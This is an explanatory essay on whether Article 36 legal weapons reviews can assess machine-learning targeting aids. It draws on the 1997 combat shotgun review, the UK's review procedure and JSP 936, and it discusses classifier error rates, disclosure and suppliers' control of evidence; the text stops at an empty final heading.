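# Can Legal Weapons Reviews Assess Machine-Learning Targeting Aids Before They Are Fielded?

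## What a legal weapons review is and what a learned targeting aid does

A legal weapons review is a state's determination of whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers usually carry it out inside the defence ministry, with help from engineers and other experts, before the armed forces put the weapon into service. The treaty basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The reviews are part of international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how parties to an armed conflict may fight.

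Many banned weapons, such as poison, gas and blinding lasers, cause harm in ways that a chemist or doctor can describe in advance. Armed forces now also buy targeting aids, which are software or hardware that helps a person find, identify, choose, track or hit a target. A fire-control aid is a targeting aid attached to a weapon, such as a rifle sight that helps time the shot. In many of these products, a machine-learning model recognises vehicles or people, and engineers derive its behaviour from examples instead of writing it as rules. Unlike a targeting aid, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated. Whether a legal review can handle a learned aid depends on what the reviewer must establish and how much anyone can establish about the model before soldiers use it.

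### Article 36 and its terms

The idea of checking weapons in advance is older than the Protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes humanitarian law, traces it in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The signatories gave up small explosive projectiles and reserved the right to reach further understandings as science improved armaments. Sweden and the United States set up formal review mechanisms in 1974, three years before the Protocol. Experts who met before the treaty negotiations were already worried about "the automation of the battlefield". When governments were drafting the treaty, some wanted an international body to judge new weapons. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), recount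 that the proposal won little support, so the task fell to each state.

Article 36 applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". A state doing any of these must establish whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds the state, would forbid using it "in some or all circumstances". The drafters left the key terms undefined, and governments and scholars have argued about them since.

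The four activities cover the whole life of a procurement project. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty begins as soon as a state studies a weapon, but that a light review is enough at that stage and a more thorough one should follow during development. For a state that makes its own weapons, the ICRC recommends reviews at the design stage, during prototype testing, and in any case before the production contract. A state that buys a finished product must conduct its own review before it signs the contract, and cannot rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government.

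Of the three terms, "weapon" is the easiest to define. Buchan takes it to cover instruments for conducting attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. He adopts a broader definition of "means" of warfare, which also includes equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. A "method" is the general way a force uses its weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks, as distinct from a particular unit's tactics.

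Whether a targeting aid falls under legal review depends partly on how a state defines a weapon. Australia's 2005 instruction on reviews listed "targeting devices" among weapons. A working group in the US defense department proposed limiting "weapon system" to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which a sight arguably lacks. The Netherlands and Switzerland have held that a targeting sensor installed as part of a missile system should be reviewed with the missile. The basis for reviewing a fire-control aid is therefore fairly clear, at least as part of the weapon it serves. It is less clear for software that proposes targets but isn't attached to a weapon.

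The ICRC counts a weapon as "new" if a state is acquiring it for the first time, even if the technology is not novel, or if engineers have modified it since an earlier review. Buchan would require a re-review only if the change is material. Turning defensive cyber software into a tool for pursuing an enemy on its own networks would be a material change, but slimming down a drone to save fuel would not. He disagrees with Australia and several scholars that systems using artificial intelligence need continuous review.

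Because of the words "in some or all circumstances", a reviewer has to consider how a weapon is used as well as the weapon itself, so the review is more than a plain yes or no. Any use of poison is unlawful, but a precise missile is lawful against a tank and unlawful against a market.

### Who must review, and who does

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol and are bound by treaty to conduct reviews, but far fewer seem to do so. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) put the number of countries known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20, and Buchan still relied on that figure in 2026. There does not seem to be a newer count. The true number may be higher, since governments publish little about their reviews and the count would miss any that review weapons without disclosing it. When the ICRC compiled its own list in 2006, only Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway,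 Sweden and the United States had given it the documents that set up their review mechanisms. France and the United Kingdom said they conducted reviews but did not share their instructions.

Non-parties owe the duty only if it also exists in customary international law, which arises when states follow a general practice because they believe the law requires it. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, an article that Cambridge University Press posted online in 2017, takes the strong position that Article 36 "is not new law" and merely codifies the duty to implement existing rules in good faith. The ICRC similarly reasons that because states may not use illegal weapons, a state that takes this seriously has to check what it buys. Supporters can add that the idea appears in two successive treaties, the second of which has very wide membership.

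Buchan finds it harder to say whether customary law requires weapons reviews. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, little practice remains outside it to show that states feel bound independently of the treaty. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, and it gives special weight to the conduct of the few states that have not joined. Only two of these, the United States and Israel, are known to review their weapons. The United States does so as policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has praised legal reviews as the best way to keep its means of warfare lawful, but has not accepted that custom requires them. The treaty parties' own poor record on reviews also weakens the case for a customary duty.

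Another argument, made by the ICRC, derives a duty of review from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan agrees that a state cannot ensure respect if it fields weapons without reviewing them, but he considers the resulting duty narrower than the one in Article 36. It requires a check before fielding, against humanitarian law alone, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study and covers all international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), likewise report that scholars remain divided and that the evidence points to a more restrictive customary rule.

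A modest customary duty of this sort seems the safest reading. It has a particular drawback for learned systems, because engineers choose the training data, which determine much of the system's later behaviour, long before anyone proposes to field it.

### The steps of a review

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, and most of what outsiders know about good practice comes from the 2006 guide. Military and legal experts from ten countries contributed to the guide, according to the ICRC's *Review of new weapons*. In 2019, The Strategist described an update as on the way, and the ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) announced a project to revise the guide in light of state practice and new technology. No updated edition appears to have come out by December 2026.

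A review starts when the office that is developing, buying or modifying a weapon submits it to the reviewing authority, which may be a standing committee or a single official. The ICRC thinks submission should be compulsory and that the authority should also be able to open a review itself. The file begins with a technical description of the weapon, including its intended targets and how it injures or destroys.

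The next part of the file is evidence of performance, which matters most for a targeting aid. The guide lists "the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism", including failure rates, along with the area a weapon covers and whether its user can limit the effects in time and space. The review also draws on medical evidence about the wounds a weapon causes and environmental studies of the damage to land and water. Much of this material comes from technical trials, known as test and evaluation. The ICRC's position is that the reviewing authority should be able to order more tests if the file doesn't contain enough evidence.

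The reviewer then has to determine the weapon's normal or expected use, meaning how the state intends and foresees its forces using it. This limits the inquiry, since a state need not predict every misuse. It does have to consider the doctrine, tactics and operating procedures that will accompany the weapon, because the same weapon may pass the review under one set of instructions and fail under another.

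The reviewer then applies the legal tests, starting with specific bans. The reviewer first checks the treaties that the state has joined, such as those on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, and then the customary prohibitions, such as those on poison and expanding bullets. Very few targeting aids will be banned under any of these.

If no specific ban applies, the reviewer considers the general ones. The Protocol forbids weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which reviewers assess by weighing the expected wounds against the military purpose. It also forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because their users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. A further rule covers widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

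Where no treaty or customary rule settles the matter, the ICRC asks reviewers to consider the Martens clause, an old treaty provision on the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan doubts that state practice supports using the clause as a separate test, and treats it as a way to interpret other rules.

Under the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a short factsheet from 2021, the reviewing authority can approve the weapon, halt the project, require modifications or restrict how the forces may use it. Restrictions should go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where soldiers will see them. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon that a reviewer clears for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people. If a review finds that the law prohibits the weapon altogether, the ICRC holds that development or purchase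 should stop as a matter of law.

### Rules about weapons and rules about attacks

Humanitarian law also has rules for conducting attacks, and these cause the most difficulty for targeting aids. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers who are surrendering or disabled by wounds are also protected. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) adds that, under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt.

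Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time.

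Whether an attack satisfies these rules depends on facts that a ministry lawyer cannot know. Buchan borrows the example of a soldier who fires the same rifle into dense woodland in two different situations. The attack is probably indiscriminate if she fires because she heard a rustle, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that an attack is coming from that wood.

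The main reason for reading the duty of review narrowly, as a check against weapons bans alone, is that commanders apply the rules on attacks case by case. A reviewer who tried to do it for them would be guessing. Goussac and Liivoja confirm that reviews have traditionally centred on the rules about means and methods of warfare, together with arms control law.

The wording of Article 36 suggests otherwise, since it refers to any applicable rule of international law and makes no exception for rules on attacks. Under the ICRC guide's middle position, a reviewer should apply the context-dependent rules as far as the weapon's characteristics and expected use allow, by considering whether soldiers could use it lawfully in foreseeable situations. For example, a reviewer can tell in advance that using a bomb with a very wide destructive radius in a town will be hard to justify. Vestner and Borgesano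 would include the targeting rules in the review when a system performs assessments that commanders used to make. Goussac and Liivoja warn more generally that a legalistic approach to what a review covers may limit its usefulness.

This choice is crucial for a targeting aid. A sight or a recognition model wounds nobody by itself, so the bans on poison and superfluous injury do not apply. The ban on indiscriminate weapons is relevant but covers only extreme cases. The ordinary danger is that the aid marks the wrong truck and somebody fires at it, which falls under the rules on distinction and precautions. A review confined to weapons bans could therefore approve a poor targeting aid without considering how it is likely to kill civilians. The broader reading is better for these products, although it requires the reviewer to know much more about how they perform.

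Buchan describes the review as a "dyadic process", meaning that it should inform commanders as well as bind them. He imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer need not reject the vehicle, because the review can give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only where it can comply with the principle of distinction. Australian guidance already allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful subject to stated "employment considerations".

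The proposal is attractive and makes good use of the words "in some or all circumstances", but it depends on testers knowing to vary speed, ground and weather. With a learned model, working out which conditions matter is a large part of the problem.

### How engineers train an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture, or a region of a picture, to one of several categories. To build one for military vehicles, engineers first collect thousands of images and have people label them as tank, military truck, civilian truck and so on. The model is a long mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, often millions, called parameters. It uses the brightness and colour values of the pixels to calculate a score for each category. At the start the parameters are random or come from a model trained on other pictures, so the scores for the new categories are useless.

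Training consists of repeated small corrections. Engineers choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's output is. A common one is −ln *p*, where *p* is the score the model gave to the correct label. If the picture shows a tank and the model gave "tank" a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the score was only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program uses calculus to work out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then moves them all slightly. After many thousands of rounds, the scores on the training images are mostly right. The engineers then test the model on labelled images they had kept aside, because good results on the training images may reflect little more than memorisation.

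No one writes a rule into the program that a tank has a turret. Training reinforces whatever pattern in the pixels lowers the loss, and that pattern may be an accident of how the images were collected. If most of the tanks were photographed on churned mud, the program may learn to identify tanks partly by the mud. Held-out images from the same collection will not expose the flaw, because most of the tanks in them are on mud too.

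An output's confidence score indicates how likely the output is to be right. Designers normally scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the categories. They can be read as probabilities only if the model is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80 per cent of outputs with a score near 0.8 are correct. Engineers can measure and improve calibration, but only for the kind of data on which they measure it.

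Somebody has to set a decision threshold, the score above which the aid raises an alert by drawing a box on a soldier's screen. A false positive is an alert for something that is not a target, and a miss is a target that produces no alert. For a given model, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. The figures below are for an invented test with 100 military trucks and 900 civilian ones.

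| Threshold | Military trucks found | Military trucks missed | Civilian trucks flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 51% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 18 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 55 | 45 | 2 | 96% |

No row is best for everyone. A crew under fire may want the first, while a lawyer worried about civilian drivers will prefer the last. Humanitarian law doesn't specify which threshold to use, and the ICRC observes that the legal definitions of combatant and military objective are hard to reduce to a formula. The threshold still has legal consequences, and a reviewer can't fully understand what the system they are approving does without knowing its setting. If users can change the setting in the field, the conditions of approval should include the permitted range.

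The last column also depends on how many of the trucks on the road are military. Let *h* be the share of military trucks that the aid finds, *f* the share of civilian trucks that it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all trucks that are military. The proportion of correct alerts is then *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). At the 0.80 threshold, *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.02. In the test, one truck in ten was military, which gives 82 per cent. On a road where one truck in a hundred is military, the same model with the same threshold gives about 29 per cent, so most of its alerts are for civilian trucks.

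This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. More often, things look different because the camera is a different make, the season has changed, or the enemy has tied branches to its vehicles or begun to use a type that was not in the original data. Error rates measured earlier may then no longer hold, and the model's confidence score is an unreliable warning of the problem. A basic classifier has to divide its scores among the categories it has, so it will give a farm machine unlike anything in its training data one of those labels, sometimes with a high score.

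### Foreseeable effects and sampled behaviour

A review, on the other hand, concerns future use. Goussac and Liivoja write that the reviewer must be able to foresee a capability's effects in the normal or expected circumstances of use, and that the opacity of machine learning can make this difficult or even impossible. The ICRC is stricter about autonomous weapons, holding that a reviewer must find such a system understandable, predictable and explainable. It says that using one whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain would amount to blind firing. Its paper does not cover decision-support tools. A person using a targeting aid still decides whether to fire, which might justify a lower standard. How far it does depends on whether that person has any independent view of the target or sees only the aid's box and score.

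Buchan gives a fuller list of the obstacles to reviewing artificial intelligence. Developers cannot always explain why a model produces a given output, so an excellent test record may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete, biased or synthetic. Some systems go on learning after they enter service. Adversaries can tamper with the software, or alter an object's appearance so that the system mistakes a school bus for a military transport. Buchan holds the technical experts responsible for satisfying the reviewer on these points. If they cannot, he expects tight conditions, such as restricting the system to defensive use or stable environments, or requiring constant human control. If even those conditions would not be enough, the reviewer may have to refuse approval.

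Reviewers do not need certainty and have never had it. To estimate how many shells in a batch are duds, testers fire a sample, and the 2006 guide treats the resulting failure rate as proper evidence. Engineers understand fuses well enough to list the conditions that affect them, such as temperature, age and the hardness of the ground. They can test across that range and have good reason to expect similar results in between. Nobody has a complete list of this kind for a learned image model. Testers can report that the model found 80 of the 100 military trucks in their pictures. Whether it will do as well on pictures taken next winter, by another drone over another country, depends on how closely the two sets of images resemble each other, in respects that the testers may not have thought to record.

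## A published review and how much states disclose

Outsiders seldom get to read a finished weapons review. One exception is the legal review of the Joint Service Combat Shotgun, which W. Hays Parks, a civilian lawyer who advised the US Army on the law of war, completed in January 1997. That October he published an article drawn from it in The Army Lawyer, a monthly journal for military lawyers. The article lays out facts, rules and reasoning in enough detail for a reader to disagree with Parks. It also shows how much a reviewer can rely on facts of a kind that nobody has for a machine-learning targeting aid.

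### The combat shotgun review

The US armed services wanted a semi-automatic shotgun to replace their pump-action ones. The Marine Corps led the programme, and the head of its procurement command asked the Army, Navy and Air Force for a joint legal review. Parks began with the specification, which called for a 12-gauge gun weighing no more than 8.5 pounds, with an effective range of at least 40 metres when loaded with standard buckshot. He then listed the expected uses, including guarding prisoners, raids, ambushes and fighting in towns. The specification also required a rail on which soldiers could mount "other sight enhancement devices". Parks went on to ask two legal questions, but neither concerned those devices.

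Much of the factual part is history. Parks's premise was that "history constitutes State practice", so he treated a long record of open use without objection as evidence that the law allows a weapon. He started with the blunderbuss and with George Washington, who encouraged his troops to load their muskets with buckshot as well as a ball. He then covered the shotgun's use in the American Civil War, the Philippines, the trenches of 1918, the jungles of Malaya and Vietnam, and base security in Saudi Arabia in 1990–91. French and British commanders had rejected shotguns for trench defence, but only because they thought bird shot too weak and double-barrelled guns too slow to reload. Parks knew of no state that had restricted the use of shotguns in combat for legal reasons.

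Germany made the only formal challenge. In July and September 1918 its troops captured two American soldiers carrying 12-gauge trench guns. On 19 September it protested, through Switzerland, that the weapon broke Article 23(e) of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which bans arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". It warned that it would execute any American prisoner found with a shotgun or shotgun ammunition, and demanded an answer before 1 October.

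By 26 September, Samuel Ansell, the Army's acting chief lawyer, had prepared a legal answer to the German protest. He read Article 23(e) as calling for a comparison between the suffering a weapon causes and the necessities of warfare. A shotgun spreads its pellets so that one shot can stop more than one charging enemy, and Ansell found it exactly analogous in that respect to a shrapnel shell or a machine gun. Each pellet was scarcely wider than a rifle bullet and much lighter. A shotgun would injure a soldier more severely than a rifle only if he was close enough for several of the nine pellets to hit him, which Ansell accepted as an unavoidable result of using small scattering projectiles. "The protest is without legal merit," he concluded. Two days later, Secretary of State Robert Lansing rejected the protest and threatened reprisals if Germany executed a single prisoner. The war ended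 six weeks later without a German reply, and there is no record that Germany carried out its threat.

Parks thought the combat shotgun should be looked at afresh because nobody had reviewed it under the programme that the Defense Department set up in 1974. He first asked whether a weapon that can wound one person several times causes superfluous injury. Under his test, it does so only if the suffering clearly outweighs the military need for the weapon. As evidence of need, he cited British findings from the counter-insurgency in Malaya that a shotgun was more likely than any other weapon to hit a man-sized target at up to 30 yards. An assault rifle had a one in eleven chance of a hit, and a submachine gun firing a five-round burst had a one in eight chance. Buckshot is also slower than a rifle bullet, so it is less likely to pass through a wall and hit a civilian.

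He judged the suffering the gun would cause by comparing it with weapons soldiers already face. A buckshot cartridge fires nine pellets, while a Claymore mine, which works much like a large shotgun, fires 760 steel balls. In 1996 a group of governments, including Germany's, had agreed to treaty language written to accommodate Claymores.

The other question was whether buckshot expands or flattens easily in the body, which a Hague Declaration of 1899 forbids for bullets. The United States never joined that declaration but follows it to the extent that the rule serves the ban on superfluous injury. Parks relied on laboratory tests. Those at Frankford Arsenal in 1962 had found that soft lead shot deformed as the gun fired. Military buckshot contains 2 to 4 per cent antimony, which hardens it, and more recent tests showed that such shot may deform mildly in soft tissue at close range but does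 not flatten easily. Parks judged that a single pellet was unlikely to wound as severely as a common military rifle bullet at the same range. He concluded that the gun and its ammunition were lawful, and lawyers for the other services and for the Defense and State Departments agreed. Choat reports in the magazine Small Arms Review that the services later bought the gun as the M1014.

In the article, an official argues for a weapon that his own client wanted. Its evidence on whether shot flattens is stronger than its argument from history. Anybody with the ammunition and a block of ballistic gelatine can repeat the flattening test, but Parks himself acknowledged that the recorded use of shotguns was mainly by American and British forces and their close allies. Germany's 1992 military manual still treated shotguns as prohibited. Parks corresponded with its author and concluded that the author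 had misread an old US Army pamphlet. Readers can judge whether that is convincing only because Parks printed the disagreement.

### Facts that a learned aid lacks

Parks could use decades-old tests of pellets because hardened lead behaved much the same in 1997 as it had in 1962. But a recognition model's error rate applies only to one version of the model under one set of conditions, so a test from before the last retraining is a test of a different product. Wound ballistics cannot supply the missing evidence, because the aid inflicts no wounds.

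The historical argument would fail even if machine-learning targeting aids had been in use for decades. States can acquiesce only in practices they can see. German soldiers knew when someone had fired buckshot at them, and their government could complain. If a model mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle, the family will probably never learn that a model was involved. Decades of silence would therefore be poor evidence that other states accept the aids' error rates.

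Comparison with existing weapons transfers better to targeting aids. The natural comparison is between a soldier using a sight that recognises people and the same soldier using an ordinary sight. The Malaya figures give a rough idea of what the evidence might look like, but they count hits on the intended target. A reviewer of a targeting aid also needs to know how often the intended target was the wrong one, and after a real battle somebody would have to establish who each casualty was. Testers can measure this in trials because they know what they put on the range, but only for the scenes they thought to stage.

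### Britain's published procedure

Britain withheld its review instructions from the ICRC in 2006, but ten years later the UK Ministry of Defence published a short account of the process, *UK Weapon Reviews*. The reviewers were serving military lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, on postings of about three years. They worked at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a ministry think tank outside the services' chains of command.

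The ministry is clearer than Article 36 about what requires legal review. The ministry's list includes sighting equipment, target acquisition equipment and "software used for processing target data". On an ordinary reading, this covers both fire-control aids and target-recommendation software.

Sari and Evans, two scholars at the University of Exeter, are less sure that the treaty itself covers decision-support systems. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (2026), they reason that a program whose output only informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack, because it doesn't determine how the force reaches the target. A program that passed targets to weapons with no decision in between could count as a method. They warn that privately developed decision-support systems may therefore fall outside mandatory review. The ministry's list is broader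 than their reading of the treaty, but a large command platform that handles targets among many other tasks is still hard to classify. When the lawyers decide that a product needs no review, as with a new radio, they record the decision in a "non-review", but the public cannot see which AI products have received one.

Reviews take place at three points in a normal procurement:

- when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, known as Initial Gate;
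- when it commits fully to buying a particular product, known as Main Gate;
- when the finished equipment enters service.

Between these points the lawyers stay in touch with the procurement team and require all relevant documents as soon as they exist, including live-firing results and computer modelling. The reviewer cites the evidence in footnotes so that later readers can see what supports each conclusion. The procurement team then checks the draft for technical mistakes, and the reviewer and a second lawyer sign it. A change in a system's use or capability leads to another review. Britain also reviews equipment that an ally has already reviewed, because the two states' obligations may differ.

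For urgent battlefield needs, the lawyers can give their review orally and write it up later. This may work for a new type of cartridge, but it suits a machine-learning aid badly, because someone has to study the data and test results, and an oral summary can easily leave out the conditions under which the model failed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) refer to how the process for urgent requirements might need to change if AI is involved.

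The 2016 procedure would give a reviewer of a machine-learning targeting aid a good file if good evidence exists. But it doesn't specify what counts as an adequate test of a model.

### What JSP 936 adds

Britain's fullest public answer to that question is in an AI policy that is separate from the review procedure. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive to everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. The November 2024 edition covers object recognition in surveillance systems and decision-support tools. The ministry committed to reviewing the policy at least every two years, and in 2025 still described it as the principal policy framework for adopting AI.

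Project teams must define the operating context for which a model is designed and explain it to the operators and the people accountable for the risk. They must set performance targets for that context and show that the model meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must also show how the system responds to reasonably foreseeable inputs that it was not designed for. The directive sets no pass mark, but it suggests that where AI replaces an existing approach, a team may aim for performance at least equal overall to what came before. Parks made this kind of comparison with the Claymore; here it would be with the old method of finding targets.

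The requirements on data are more specific. Teams must keep separate data for training, testing during development, and verification, which a separate team carries out. Where possible, they should collect the verification data independently and include cases at and beyond the edge of the intended conditions. This would help with the problem of tanks on churned mud described earlier. Teams must also record where the data came from, keep every dataset that influences the output under version control, and supply each model with information, such as its known errors and weaknesses, that lets others take the risks into account when using it.

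This attention to data is needed because engineers can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it in ordinary software, but often cannot in machine learning, as the UK Ministry of Defence concedes. The team must instead show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent. For a lawyer, the training data are therefore in effect part of the specification, and a review file that does not describe them is incomplete.

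Several of these rules allow exceptions. The directive uses "must" for duties and "should" for good practice, and it says only that verification data "should" be collected independently. Projects that cannot comply may depart from the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. The covering note describes the whole document as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development.

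The directive contains little about law. Teams must seek legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant stages afterwards, and must tell the people concerned about any controls that keep the system's use lawful. They must also analyse which functions the human and the machine each perform, partly to supply evidence for legal reviews. Sari and Evans count three paragraphs on legal matters against almost fifty on ethics, and find no mention of law in the passages on assurance. The second part of JSP 936, a handbook for practitioners, had a section reserved for legal governance, but the ministry had not published it by late May 2026. Project teams therefore have some detailed guidance on how to test a model but very little on which results would satisfy a lawyer.

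### Three levels of disclosure

A state can disclose that it reviews weapons, how it reviews them, or what it found. In its 2006 answer to the ICRC, France disclosed only that it reviews weapons. Britain has since begun to disclose how it conducts its reviews. Australia issued a public guide in 2024, and the other states that gave the ICRC the documents establishing their reviews have also disclosed at least part of their procedures.

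Belgium described its review practice at a 2016 meeting in Sanremo, and the ICRC published an account of the meeting. Belgian reviewers apply the usual specific and general bans. They also review any weapon already in the arsenal if a modification, such as a new accessory, changes its function. This would seem to cover a rifle fitted with a machine-learning sight.

The United States has disclosed the most, at least for conventional arms. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare* lists other memoranda that Parks published, on expanding ammunition against terrorists, lasers as antipersonnel weapons, an experimental rifle programme and open-tip sniper ammunition. The Air Force JAG Corps' *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War* also notes that some of his reviews are public. These memoranda concern weapons whose effects a physicist or a surgeon can measure, and they owe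 much to Parks's own interest in writing.

The treaty gives some support for disclosure at the second level, since Article 84 of the Protocol allows other parties to ask a state about its review procedure. The ICRC has pressed states to share their processes but has not insisted that they share the outcomes. Disclosing only the procedure is sensible for a shotgun, because an outsider who knows the procedure can supply most of the facts independently. For a learned aid, that outsider would still lack the error rates and, in most cases, access to the model.

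### Reasons for secrecy and replies

The main reason for secrecy, given by the UK Ministry of Defence, is that reviews deal with classified material about how weapons perform and how forces use them. This reason is stronger for recognition aids than for guns. An enemy gains little from learning that buckshot hardly flattens, but it could use a list of the conditions in which a model misses vehicles to hide its own. A ministry therefore has some of its best grounds for withholding the figures that matter most to the legal judgement.

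A second reason is legal privilege, the rule that keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential. A reviewer who expects publication may write less candidly about doubts, and candour matters a great deal when the evidence is a sample of uncertain relevance. A third reason is that suppliers' training data, test results and model designs may be trade secrets. JSP 936 tells teams to respect security, privacy and intellectual property when they explain a system to people who deal with it. If teams cannot give full visibility, they should find another way to help those people understand the system well enough.

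None of this justifies complete silence. Britain's 2016 paper discloses the procedure but no results, and there is no obvious sign that it has helped anyone defeat a British weapon. Privilege protects the client, who can waive it, and Parks kept the advice itself on file and published an article derived from it. States can also redact. In the public edition of JSP 936, the ministry replaced references to internal rules with a stock phrase in brackets, and it says this makes no material difference to the content.

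Publishing a review can also correct mistakes. According to the Lieber Institute, some US Army lawyers in Iraq believed that open-tip sniper rounds were hollow-points designed to expand in the body. Parks explained in his review that the small opening was there for accuracy at long range. Similar misunderstandings seem at least as likely with confidence scores, which look like probabilities but may not be.

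A redacted review of a machine-learning targeting aid could state the intended use, the legal questions, who collected the test data, whether the supplier had seen that data, and which version of the model the lawyers cleared. It could report that the clearance carried conditions without listing the sensitive ones. AI companies already publish similar documents, called system cards, about their own models. Outsiders could use a redacted review to judge whether the reviewers had asked sensible questions, but would have to trust that the error rates were low enough.

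Confidential sharing between states could supply part of the missing scrutiny. British reviewers keep in touch with counterparts in allied states, and in 2015 they hosted a forum where fourteen states compared methods. A draft text from talks in Geneva also includes a clause on voluntary exchange. An allied lawyer with a security clearance could read figures that are withheld from the press. However, allies who buy the same product may overlook the same problems, and the people most exposed to its mistakes are excluded from these exchanges.

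### The supplier's hold on the evidence

Secrecy towards the public matters less if the reviewer sees everything, but often the reviewer may not. At the Sanremo meeting, Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said that many states rely on manufacturers' information and on reviews by others. A ministry can test a shell by buying a batch and firing it. It can also test a finished recognition model on its own pictures, but it cannot work out from the model which scenes the supplier trained it on, who labelled them, or how many earlier test results the supplier discarded.

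The way armed forces now buy software makes this worse. Under the older approach, a ministry sets out a requirement and pays a contractor to meet it, so a lawyer can be involved from Initial Gate. Sari and Evans describe a second route, in which companies develop products with private money and then offer them for sale. British forces have been testing drones and fire-control software from one such company, Helsing. Article 36 binds states, so a company developing a product independently does not have to conduct a review. By the time the ministry's lawyers first see the product, the company has already settled the training data.

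JSP 936 gives the ministry some means of resisting. If the AI comes from abroad, a senior officer responsible for AI must be satisfied that both the system and its data meet British policy. The ministry has also launched the AI Model Arena, an online platform where suppliers test their models on defence tasks. If officials keep the test images to themselves, such a platform could produce evidence free of the supplier's influence. A contract that gives the reviewer access to data records and failed tests would help more, but a ministry has to ask for that access before signing.

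Sari and Evans want the ministry to tell industry much earlier what the law requires of a product. JSP 936 instructs developers to get their own legal advice. Sari and Evans accept this for matters such as intellectual property, but object that a company can't decide what Britain's obligations in war are. Most British AI firms are small, and many have no lawyer. Even a specialist would struggle, because nobody has agreed whether a "high level of certainty" about a target means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. If the ministry waits until a product is finished to give guidance, it may face an expensive redesign, restrictions that make the product useless, or pressure to read the law generously.

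Sari and Evans take an example from a set of official training cards that shows what early guidance might contain. In it, a commander orders an urgent strike on the recommendation of an imaginary AI system that has flawed information about where civilians are. The system has not flagged its uncertainty or explained its advice, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. Sari and Evans conclude that designers must give operators whatever they need to satisfy themselves that the system's output is consistent with the law. A supplier could meet part of that requirement at the design stage, for instance by including a display of how old the data on civilians are. Adding the display to a finished product could be much harder.

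Under the proposal, the ministry could issue minimum evidence requirements, required warnings, and minimum performance levels for particular uses, which is far more guidance than a small company has now. The proposal will not produce a table of approved error rates, because on Sari and Evans's own account the law depends on context, and nobody can list every circumstance in which forces might use a system.

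Sari and Evans suggest that the lawyers who conduct Article 36 reviews should also advise industry, although they describe that team's capacity as "limited and already stretched". Advising industry could also compromise the lawyers' independence, because those who have helped a company design its product may find it awkward to reject it two years later. The second signature on British reviews offers some protection if it comes from someone who did not give the earlier advice, but that person may be hard to find in an office of three.

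## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every weapon the armed forces intend to buy. A weapon may also undergo performance testing and, if it is autonomous enough, need approval from a few senior officials under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon decides whether an AI weapon is lawful in the legal review, although public debate often treats the directive as the place for that decision. A targeting aid that leaves the firing to a human normally does not need the senior officials' approval.

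### Three checks and who carries them out

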